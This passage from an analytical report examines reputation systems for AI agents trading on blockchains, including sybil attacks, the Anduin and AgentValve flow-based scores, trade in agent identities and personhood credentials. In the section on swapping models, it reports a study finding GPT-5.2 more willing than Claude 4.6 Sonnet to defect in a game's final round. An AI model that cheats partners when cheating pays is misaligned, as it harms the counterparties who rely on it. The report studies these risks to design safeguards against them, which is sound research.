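- ERC-8294, which its authors submitted in June, would let a network of validators check an agent's work in place of a single one. A caller could require validators from several independent operators, according to 林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*. It leaves the existing contracts unchanged, and somebody would still have to establish that the operators really are independent.
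- ERC-8436 and ERC-8444 entered Ethereum's repository as drafts in October. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes them as covering group decisions and links between directory entries and records on a blockchain.

### Later counts

Later measurements show that the registry had grown, but it had not clearly become more useful. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by 9 June, and 95% of them had no reviewer. About nine in ten of the rest had exactly one, so their average rating was one party's opinion. Agents rarely rated other agents. Commenters on the post pointed out that much of what agents do may not be recorded on a blockchain, and OB-David replied that Ethereum's high fees probably limit what is recorded there.

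Jin and colleagues counted 527,270 ratings across 26 networks on 3 August, 79% of them on Base. Their numbers come from a public index and aren't directly comparable with those of Xiong and colleagues. For example, they give 11,705 ratings on BNB, fewer than half the number Xiong and colleagues found there in May. By October, ASPERN had read 941,317 registrations, of which 22% had a readable description. None of these later studies repeated the funding test, so nobody knows whether the share of linked reviewers has changed.

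### Refusing partners on the basis of these scores

If the scores reflected how agents behave, an agent's scores on different blockchains should roughly agree. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB and Base, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. For 28 agents with ratings on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but a sample of 159 makes one stronger than about 0.2 unlikely.

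Nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. A buyer that refused everyone below 90 would accept almost all of them on BNB and reject some of them on Base. The buyer has no good reason to believe either score, even though part of the disagreement is expected because the labels differ and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The agents had also declared the links between their own identities, and nobody had verified those links.

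Proposals such as *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's scores from several blockchains. Xiong and colleagues warn that combining scores before the individual registries are reliable would spread manipulation from the weakest registry to the rest.

A simple model shows how much noise in the scores weakens refusal. Suppose each deal creates a gain of 1. A fair seller keeps half of it, a greedy seller keeps everything, and buyers refuse every seller with a low score. Fair sellers have a low score a fraction b of the time, and greedy sellers a fraction g of the time. A fair seller then earns an average of 0.5(1 − b) per potential buyer, and a greedy seller earns 1 − g. Fair sellers earn more only if g is greater than (1 + b)/2.

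For greed to earn less than fairness, greedy sellers must have low scores more than half the time, even if fair sellers never have them. If fair sellers have low scores 40% of the time, greedy sellers must have them more than 70% of the time. If scores are unrelated to conduct, greed always earns twice as much as fairness, and refusing more sellers prevents deals without discouraging greed. A buyer who refused sellers with low scores in these registries in May would have been close to this last case.

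The ratings are an even worse guide to how sellers divide the gain. Common labels include trust, liveness and quality on Ethereum, personality and knowledge on BNB, and contract risk on Base. A seller that charges nine cents for the table of shipping prices and delivers it promptly could deserve top ratings on nearly all of these. Payment records add the price, but not what the table was worth to the buyer or what it cost to supply. They also can't show whether the buyer looked at a score before paying, or which sellers it turned down.

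Researchers could partly address this by comparing what different sellers charge for the same service. If one seller keeps offering the table at three cents, supplying it probably costs no more than that, and a seller who charges nine cents starts to look greedy. But researchers would first have to match payments to agents, and Xiong and colleagues could do this only for direct payments to a wallet that only one agent had declared as its own.

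## Tests of reputation scores built to withstand fake identities

The registry's scores fail largely because one operator can create any number of reviewers. Two systems from 2026, Anduin and AgentValve, are designed to make the extra identities worthless rather than to detect them. Both build on older results about what a network open to everyone can and can't achieve.

### Why an open network can't count its members

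In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on an open network can tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the computer has to test identities itself or let others vouch for them.

A test for fake identities must require work that one machine can't do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a hard puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so an attacker with a thousand times as much computing power can pass as a thousand machines. If the tests take place at different times, even a weak attacker can acquire any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

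Vouching adds further weaknesses. If three accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. And if 900 honest members don't coordinate their tests, an attacker that can pass only one test at a time can still get 300 identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of three.

To prevent fake identities, members would need nearly equal resources, they would all have to test one another at the same time, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. The alternative is an authority that certifies identities, like the intermediary Friedman and Resnick proposed. Douceur notes that some networks already depend on one implicitly, for example when they derive identities from internet addresses.

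### Scores that depend on who is asking

A market doesn't need to count its members if the fake ones have no influence. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric score can guarantee this. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who is who. An average over all reviewers is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's link-counting method for web pages. Under any symmetric score, an attacker can sometimes improve its rank with fake identities, even if it can add only one (Loiseau 2016, *Network Economics*, lecture slides).

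An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation score by copying the whole market. Suppose a market has 1,000 identities, including one much-admired seller. An attacker creates another 1,000 and has them rate one another exactly as the originals did. The two halves are now identical, so the admired seller and its fake copy must have the same symmetric score.

A score can withstand an attacker that uses fake identities to copy every rating in the market if the score starts from somebody the user already trusts. A buyer can start from itself, because the attacker can't create a link from the real buyer to the copies.

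### A hundred identities behind one link

Maximum flow is the best-known score of this kind. It treats trust like water in pipes and asks how much can run from the buyer to a given seller. Take a small network in which each link has a capacity in dollars:

- The buyer trusts Ann's agent with 8 and Bob's agent with 6.
- Ann's agent trusts an honest seller with 5, and Bob's agent trusts the same seller with 4.
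- Bob's agent has also been fooled into trusting an attacker with 5.

The honest seller scores 9, because 5 units of trust can reach it through Ann's agent and 4 through Bob's. The attacker scores 5. It then creates a hundred fake sellers and gives each a link worth 1,000. Every route to them crosses the one link worth 5, so all hundred together can receive no more than 5 units of trust at once.

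If the buyer instead scores each fake seller separately, each gets the full 5, and the buyer could lose 500 by risking up to that score on each one. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that maximum flow limits each fake identity's score but not the sum of their scores, which can grow without limit.

An attacker can also rise in rank by lowering others' scores. If a rival scores 6, and 3 of that reaches it through the attacker, the attacker can withdraw its trust and leave the rival with 3. For this reason, Loiseau lists maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks, although Stannat and colleagues describe it as protecting both. Systems that use past payments as links are less vulnerable to this attack, because nobody can withdraw a payment recorded on a blockchain.

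*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies maximum flow to past successful trades in online marketplaces. It approves a purchase if the flow from buyer to seller is large enough to cover it. Anduin adapts this idea to rank sellers, and AgentValve uses it to limit losses.

### How Anduin ranks sellers

Ramji and colleagues built Anduin from 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains over the 157 days to 26 August 2026. Suppose a buyer already pays a seller of weather data and now wants shipping prices. Anduin finds other customers of the weather seller and the shipping-price sellers they pay. Trust passes from the buyer to the weather seller, then to another customer, then to the new seller. In the basic version, each link's weight is the total payments between the two parties it connects.

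An attacker's wallets can pay its own seller at almost no cost, but to get onto a route they must also pay the weather seller, and the attacker does not get that money back.

Anduin's three algorithms differ in how freely they use the buyer's own link. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer has paid the known seller $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to the known seller and the new one, and another has paid $1 to each.

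- Strict flow makes the two customers share the buyer's $4, so the new seller scores 4.
- Summed flow gives each customer a separate $4 to draw on. The larger customer contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, for a score of 5.
- Amplified flow doubles the buyer's link to $8, because two customers lead to the new seller, and lets them share it. The score is 8.

Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars with the sellers a buyer already uses can't score above m under any of the three scoring methods, however many wallets it creates.

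### What reaching first place costs

To test the rankings, Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments up to 21 June and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers returned in that time and tried a seller that was new to them but already had at least two customers. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate sellers each.

The researchers then added an imaginary fake seller with unlimited fake customers and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given place on all 813 lists.

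| Ranking rule | Top suggestion correct | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

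The 813 buyers spent $41,331 in total during the 90 days. Taking first place under amplified flow costs $8,259, or 20% of that total, which is the figure in the paper's headline result. This is about 23 times the $358 it costs under the standard similarity rule (collaborative filtering), which counts shared customers. The two rules have almost the same accuracy.

The advantage is smaller for an attacker who doesn't need first place. Getting into the top 25 costs 11 times as much as under the similarity rule, but still only $554 for all 813 buyers.

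Strict flow is harder to manipulate at these lower ranks but gives poor suggestions, because it produces ties for 78% of buyers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* reports a similar trade-off for a different design, which ranks each account by whichever of several measures it does worst on. In simulations, this design lowered the rank of large networks of fake identities, but it also ranked honest accounts less accurately by quality.

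Protection is also weakest for the buyers who spend the most. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, or about $140 a day, and an attacker could top its list for $291, about two days of that spending. The 79 biggest buyers accounted for 91% of all spending, and topping their lists costs $5,490. Topping the lists of the other 734 buyers costs another $2,769, which is 74% of the $3,765 they had spent. An attacker would therefore do best to target a few rich agents.

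For very small purchases, even the similarity rule may be enough to make cheating unprofitable. Selling one worthless six-cent table to each of the 813 buyers would bring in about $49, far less than the $358 it costs to reach the top of their lists.

### Where an attacker might pay less

The $358 cost of beating the similarity rule is mostly network fees, which Ramji and colleagues set at 1.7 cents per payment. The facilitator normally covers that fee, so an attacker could beat the rule for much less. The $217,539 cost of beating the popularity ranking would nearly vanish, because it is the cost of making 12.8 million fake payments.

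Amplified flow has a related problem in this test. The links included the fee as well as the payment, so a one-cent purchase added 2.7 cents of trust. If the facilitator paid the fee, an attacker making one-cent purchases could reach the same score for about a third of the reported cost. Leaving fees out of the links would fix this and would lower the share of correct top suggestions only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

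The $8,259 also buys the attacker real data and computing from honest sellers, which lowers the attack's net cost if the attacker can use or resell them.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays. Suppose a seller owned by the attacker has made one honest six-cent sale to the buyer. The attacker then creates a hundred wallets, and each pays six cents to that seller and six cents to a second seller that the attacker also owns. The attacker gets all this money back, but the second seller now scores $6 under summed or amplified flow. A thousand wallets would raise the score to $60. Only strict flow keeps it at six cents. Summed and amplified flow, the two more accurate versions, therefore protect a buyer well against strangers but poorly against a seller that has dealt honestly with it once.

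The suggestions may also be less useful than their accuracy implies. A suggestion counts as correct if it matches what the buyer did next, whether or not the purchase went well. Ramji and colleagues removed payments that a wallet made to itself, but they describe no filter for the clusters of linked wallets behind much x402 traffic. Some of the correct suggestions may therefore come from a platform's software paying the platform's own services.

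### How AgentValve limits the money at risk

AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the dictator-game model), deals with the problem of a hundred sellers that each score 5. It treats trust as something a payment uses up while the outcome is unknown. A purchase takes three steps:

1. The buyer's software finds one or more routes to the seller with enough free trust to cover the price.
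2. A program on the blockchain checks the routes, pays the seller and reserves that much trust on every link.
3. The buyer reports the outcome. A good report frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller equal to the price. A neutral report, or none before a deadline, only frees the trust. A bad report destroys it.

If the hundred fake sellers in the small network each offer something for $1, the first five sales reserve all the trust on the link worth 5, and the program blocks the sixth. Creating more fake identities can't raise this limit, because it applies to the whole group.

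The buyer doesn't get its money back, and bad reports also harm honest agents on the route. After five such reports, the buyer's link to Bob's agent falls from 6 to 1, and the honest seller's score falls from 9 to 6.

A new seller starts with no links. To get one, it pays a fee that it can't recover, and a trusted starting agent extends it trust equal to the fee. Someone has to choose these starting agents, and AgentValve assumes they are honest, so it still needs some trusted authority. But its fee works better than a flat charge for every name. A seller of six-cent tables can begin with a few cents, while a cheat who wants to put $1,000 at risk on its first day has to pay $1,000.

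Honest sales then increase the amount a seller could steal. After 340 sales at six cents, all with good reports, the seller of shipping prices has earned $20.40 of trust from its customers. If cheated customers complained promptly, it could steal only about that sum plus whatever trust remains from its entry fee. A plain average of ratings would set no such limit.

The limit applies at any one moment, not over time. If buyers notice stale prices only after the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud.

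Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a network of 1,055 wallets that owned registered agents. They derived its 1,628 links from real transfers on Ethereum, counting every transfer as a satisfied purchase. They then marked parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 fake identities. The money at risk never exceeded the capacity of the links into the hostile parts. Under two other rules, which used global feedback totals, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

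In these tests, the limit worked as the theorem predicts. The tests provide little evidence of how much better AgentValve would do in practice, because the researchers set up the two comparison rules so that each extra identity added the same amount of risk.

### False complaints and blocked routes

Bad reports destroy trust, so a dishonest buyer can use them to do damage. It first has to buy from an honest seller and report satisfaction, which gives it a link into the honest part of the network. It can then buy from a more distant seller and complain, which destroys trust on every link of the route between them.

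AgentValve restricts the length of routes to limit how much trust between honest agents an attacker can destroy. If a route can have at most H links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of that trust. With a limit of 16 links, an attack on an artificial network reached the full 15 dollars. On the Ethereum network, the average was about 3 dollars because low-capacity links on the routes limited the attack.

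The damage can still be serious if the attacker chooses its links well. Cutting the most important link in the Ethereum network disconnected 12% of the pairs that could reach each other, and cutting five disconnected 30%. The artificial networks, which had many more alternative routes, were barely affected.

Reservations stop two payments from relying on the same trust, but they make another attack possible. A hostile buyer can repeatedly make a purchase and say nothing until the deadline, which keeps honest buyers from using the reserved routes in the meantime. If the seller is an accomplice, the attacker gets its money back and pays only network fees.

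Zhang and colleagues have no full solution to this attack. Limits on the length and number of routes reduce how much trust one payment can block. Zhang and colleagues also suggest reserving less trust on links nearer the seller, so a payment of 4 might reserve 16, 8 and then 4, but this requires far more trust near the buyer. A shorter deadline would free blocked routes sooner but give cheated buyers less time to complain.

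### Sellers and buyers without links

Both designs automatically penalize newcomers. A seller that takes a new name loses all its links, but an honest newcomer also has none. Anduin can't suggest a seller until a customer with links to the buyer has paid it. Of the 813 buyers, 9% chose a seller that was not on their list.

Buyers also need a history, because Anduin makes no suggestions to a wallet that has never paid anyone. Ramji and colleagues propose starting such wallets from a curated list. This affects many wallets, since most appear only briefly and leave few histories to work with. Of the 136,646 buyers in the test, fewer than 3% paid anyone in the following 30 days.

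AgentValve lets new buyers make a first payment through a trusted starting agent, but sparse links limit the payments they can make after that. In the Ethereum network, fewer than 2% of ordered pairs had any route between them. Among 100 sampled pairs with a route, the program could carry only half the payments, even at the most generous settings tested. Most of these payments were probably worth around $12, so a six-cent purchase would go through more often, but only where a route exists. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, nearly every payment went through, which suggests the problem would ease in a larger and better-connected market.

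Approving a common payment through AgentValve also costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, so the protection could cost more than three times as much as the table of shipping prices. Reporting the outcome costs extra. On Ethereum, the system therefore makes sense only for larger deals, though a cheaper blockchain would help.

### Custom without satisfaction or a fair split

Anduin's data record payments but not whether the buyer was satisfied. About half of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them. If two hundred buyers each pay once for stale prices, the seller gains two hundred links and loses none when they discover the fraud. The seller has little reason to change its name, because Anduin keeps no record of bad conduct.

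Repeat purchases on different days are better evidence, and faking them takes time as well as money. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a seller, the top suggestion was correct for 25.5% of buyers, the best result in the paper.

Even satisfied repeat customers may be getting a poor share of the gain. Suppose two sellers each deliver a hundred accurate tables, one at six cents each and the other at nine. In AgentValve, the first earns $6 of trust and the second $9, enough in both cases to support another hundred sales at the same price, so the second seller isn't penalized for charging more. Anduin can rank the greedier seller higher when links are measured in dollars, because its customers have paid it more.

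A buyer could choose the cheapest of Anduin's 25 best-ranked sellers, which would let competition push prices down. But places in the top 25 are also the cheapest to buy, and a fake seller that delivers nothing can undercut everyone. Counting payments instead of dollars would remove Anduin's bias towards high prices and make its suggestions slightly more accurate, but an attacker could then raise its score with the smallest payments that honest sellers accept.

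## Impersonated, sold and repurposed identities, and ties to an accountable owner

Scores like Anduin's make a good record expensive to fake, but a cheat may be able to take over a real one. Even if the seller of shipping prices earned all 340 of its ratings honestly, they are a poor guide for the next buyer when somebody has copied the seller's name, stolen its key or bought its identity, or when the owner has replaced the model that earned them.

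### What a signature proves

An agent on these networks signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the signer controlled the private key, but not who the signer was, how they got the key, or what software they were running.

An imitator can copy an agent's name and description and produce valid signatures with its own key, which fools any buyer that doesn't know which key to expect. CryptoSlate reports that ERC-8004 also lets an agent prove that it controls the web domain it lists. The proof is optional, and an imitator could register a similar domain and prove control of that.

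A thief who steals the owner's key does more damage, because the thief also gets the registry number and the ratings. Xiong and colleagues explain that an agent's payout wallet changes only with a signature from the new wallet. CryptoSlate presents this rule as protection against hijacked payments. The rule stops an owner from listing a wallet it doesn't control, but a thief who can act as the owner can still list their own wallet, because they can sign for it. The thief's signatures look exactly like the owner's, so no one can tell from the public ledger alone how often this happens.

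### Agents as transferable property

An ERC-8004 identity is the same type of token as a digital collectible and, according to Ethereum's specification, is immediately transferable with ordinary apps. A transfer clears the payout wallet, but the ratings stay attached to the agent's number, so the new owner gets them.

Transfers are common, although the known cases look more like platforms distributing identities than owners selling reputations. Besides Nookplot's transfers, Xiong and colleagues found that another platform, Execution Market, had sent 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses. The ledger records transfers but not the reasons for them, so these figures don't establish how many agents were transferred for their ratings.

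A careful buyer could look up an agent's last transfer on the ledger and ignore older ratings. This check would miss sales in which the owner hands over the agent's private key or sells the company that holds it, because neither leaves a transfer on the ledger.

### When a sale preserves good conduct

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes owner. Good names always find buyers, but in every equilibrium some of those buyers are bad sellers. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad sellers have a reason to buy a reputation because, unlike good sellers, they can't build one themselves.

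Suppose a seller trades for two periods and earns 8 per period under a good name and 5 under a new one. A good seller that starts with a new name earns 5 and then 8, so it would gain 3 by buying a good name instead. A bad seller that takes a new name each period earns 5 both times. If it buys a good name and customers abandon that name after the first failure, it earns 8 and then 5, also a gain of 3. But if customers believed that only good sellers buy good names, they would blame a failure on bad luck and keep paying, and the bad seller would gain 6. It would then outbid the good seller, so the customers' belief would be wrong.

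An average of many ratings falls slowly when bad ratings arrive, which helps someone who buys an identity in order to cheat. If the 340 ratings average 90 out of 100, it takes 43 ratings of zero to bring the average below 80. If only one cheated customer in ten leaves a rating, the new owner can cheat about 430 customers before that happens. At $100 a deal, that would bring in about $43,000, so a cheat could afford to pay a lot for the name.

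Trade in names can also give owners who are about to leave a market a reason to stay honest, which they normally lack. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, found that owners close to retirement work as hard as younger ones if they can sell their names, since a failure would lower the name's price. However, more able sellers can't outbid less able ones for good names.

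Hidden trade can also weaken the incentives of owners who are not about to retire. A two-period version of the model assumes that good sellers and other sellers are equally likely to buy names, and that the other sellers make no effort. In this version, hidden trade reduces the premium that a good name earns over a new one if the share of good sellers times their chance of success is below two thirds. If good sellers succeed 95% of the time, hidden trade reduces the premium when they make up 60% of the market and increases it when they make up 80%.

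Trade in names looks worse in other models. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that this trade can reduce what they earn from their reputations before then. Filipovich (2000) found that in several model economies, trade in names doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse.

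Reputation can survive a sale much better when customers see it happen and can judge the new owner quickly. Hakenes and Peitz use the example of a doctor's practice, where patients know that the doctor has changed and learn how good the new one is after one treatment. A good doctor keeps the most valuable patients, many of whom would soon leave a bad one, so good doctors are willing to pay more for a practice with many such patients, which gives the patients good reason to stay. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also found that customers can keep trusting a name after a visible sale, and that competent firms can set themselves apart by buying such names.

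The same reasoning applies to an agent with regular customers. Suppose a hundred customers each buy a six-cent table every day and would leave after one bad table. An honest new owner earns $4 a day from them, while a cheat collects $6 once, so the honest owner can easily outbid the cheat. The honest owner loses this advantage if customers each buy once and rely on a public average, because the cheat then makes six cents per sale, compared with the honest owner's four, until the average falls.

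### A new model behind an old name

An owner can change an agent's behaviour without selling its identity. De Melo and colleagues found GPT-5.2 much more willing than Claude 4.6 Sonnet to defect in a final round. If an owner switched an agent from Claude 4.6 Sonnet to GPT-5.2, its key, name and ratings would stay the same, but its record would be misleading about how it behaves in final rounds, when cheating is most tempting. New instructions could have a similar effect.

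The registry can store details such as a version number, but owners don't have to supply them. Xiong and colleagues found that owners had updated these details after registration for 5% of agents on Base and almost none on Ethereum or BNB. Most registered agents are placeholders, so these figures are weak evidence of how often working agents change.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't handle cases where an agent's code is replaced. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain. They have measured the overhead of the proofs in a prototype and simulated the reputation scores, but haven't tested a complete system. Proof that the code is unchanged may not cover a model that the code calls over the internet.

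It isn't obvious what should happen to the ratings after a change. If every upgrade erased them, honest owners would face the newcomer penalty each time, and some would keep outdated software to avoid it. But if nothing marked the change, buyers would rely on ratings that a different system had earned. Showing ratings separately for each version would be a reasonable compromise, especially alongside a record for the principal, who chose the change.

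### Records that follow the principal

If each principal had a single record, complaints against a seller would stay on its record after it dropped its name, and fifty reviewing wallets with one owner would count as one reviewer. Xiong and colleagues recommend a cap on reviewers with a common funder, which is a step towards this. They also propose letting an attested identity show which wallets belong together, and extending the ban on self-review to all wallets in the owner's funding group.

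Ownership records on the ledger aren't enough to tie agents to an accountable owner. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two patterns of mass registration, in which many single-use addresses register one agent each or a few addresses register dozens. A limit per address would restrict only the second, and it would also penalise some innocent owners. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that one contract held 605 identities for separate services on the Olas platform. If these identities shared a reputation record, one bad service would damage the reputations of the other 604.

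Existing identity schemes supply parts of the link between an agent and an accountable owner. The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for decentralized identifiers, which are lasting identifiers that the user controls instead of a platform. Xiong and colleagues note that these establish identity but not how the holder behaves. ERC-8226, a draft that its developers describe in an Ethereum discussion thread, would let a verified principal give an agent permission to act within a set scope, period and spending limit. Contracts for regulated tokens would check the permission before a transfer. This would show that a verified party authorized a payment, but a market would still have to collect that party's record.

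How much a market can require of agents depends on who governs it. The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, written for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. Organisations that share rules could require every agent to have a named principal and expel those who cheat. Nobody can enforce this in an open registry, and the framework lists agent identity standards, on which controls depend, among the gaps.

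Even a perfect link carries over only what the record contains, which is seldom how the gain was divided.

### Personhood credentials and verified pseudonyms

A personhood credential proves that a distinct human being stands behind an account, ideally without revealing who they are. It makes extra identities harder to get but doesn't show how the holder behaves. In *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, Makridis (2026) combines such credentials with lasting pseudonyms. An issuer checks a person privately, the person uses the pseudonym in public, and good standing attaches to a credential that the holder can't transfer.

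The paper's economic model concerns online abuse but also applies to cheating sellers. Let p be the chance that others detect misconduct, s how much more a good standing is worth than a newcomer's, and k the cost of a new identity. If we ignore the discounting of future losses, misconduct is profitable when the gain exceeds p(s + k).

Sending stale data to two hundred buyers saves the seller $4. If the chance of being caught (p) is 0.5 and a caught seller loses standing worth $3 (s), a new identity has to cost at least $5 (k) to make this unprofitable. Personhood checks raise k, and making standing non-transferable raises s. A lasting pseudonym raises p because it makes separate incidents easier to connect. But verification also keeps some honest people out because it takes time, costs money and reduces their privacy. Makridis compares institutions by argument and leaves the testing to later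 field experiments.

For AI agents, the principal would hold the main credential and give each agent a limited one with its own budget, permitted tasks and expiry date. Serious misuse by an agent would then damage the principal's standing. A person could still have several pseudonyms, and Makridis proposes adding up their voting power through proofs that don't reveal the connection between them to the public. A market could limit the weight of one person's ratings in the same way.

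Non-transferable credentials would prevent open sales of a reputation, but holders could still rent them out. Such credentials would also remove the benefit that Tadelis found, since an owner who can't sell a good name has less to lose by cheating just before leaving. If the record follows the owner into other markets, this loss matters only for owners who are leaving for good.

### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

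If an agent shows the same credential everywhere, competitors may be able to work out what its principal buys and from whom. To prevent this, the agent can disclose only the fact a partner needs, such as that the holder is in good standing. It can also use unlinkable identifiers for different markets, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, although a cheat would then start with a clean record in each market. Makridis would also keep personal data off public ledgers, where nobody can reliably erase it.

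Makridis describes a much blunter approach in South Korea, where large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, and had to store the information for up to six months after a post disappeared. Participation fell, but there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts fell substantially, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. The case suggests that verification can burden everyone without doing much to deter misconduct, but it concerned speech, so it is only indirect evidence about trade, where people already accept more identification.

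Some honest people can't get a credential because they lack the documents, devices or access to an approved issuer. A market could help them by accepting several issuers, including community groups whose members vouch for people they know. This would also limit any single issuer's power to shut somebody out. However, community groups may favour their friends, and the issuers would have to compare lists to prevent duplicates, which would bring back some central control. A rating system that counts each person once could tolerate far fewer duplicates than a market where the main risk is a few large frauds.

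A lasting record also makes mistakes more harmful, because an honest owner can't escape an undeserved bad reputation by changing names. Makridis therefore calls for reasons, appeals and penalties that can expire, and for separating the issuer's job of verifying facts from the platform's decision to exclude someone. In the dictator-game model, fairness was also higher when players could recover a good name. But recovery needs limits, because a cheat could get a fresh start if lost keys were easy to replace.

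### Owners who form new companies

Many principals are companies, and an owner may be able to form a new one cheaply. If forming one costs $100, a record tied to the company works much like a $100 entry fee. It would deter the seller who saves $4 by selling stale data, but not an agent that could steal $10,000.

A reset costs more if one company runs many agents. A company with a thousand agents whose records are worth $5 each would lose $5,000 by starting again. An owner who plans to cheat can avoid this loss by putting the dishonest agents in a separate company from the start.

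A market could instead attach the record to the people who control the company, so that their next company inherits it. This would stop owners who use their own names from escaping a bad record, but not those who pay someone else to be the owner on paper. For large deals, the market would probably still need a stake, though a smaller one than if owners had nothing to lose by starting again.
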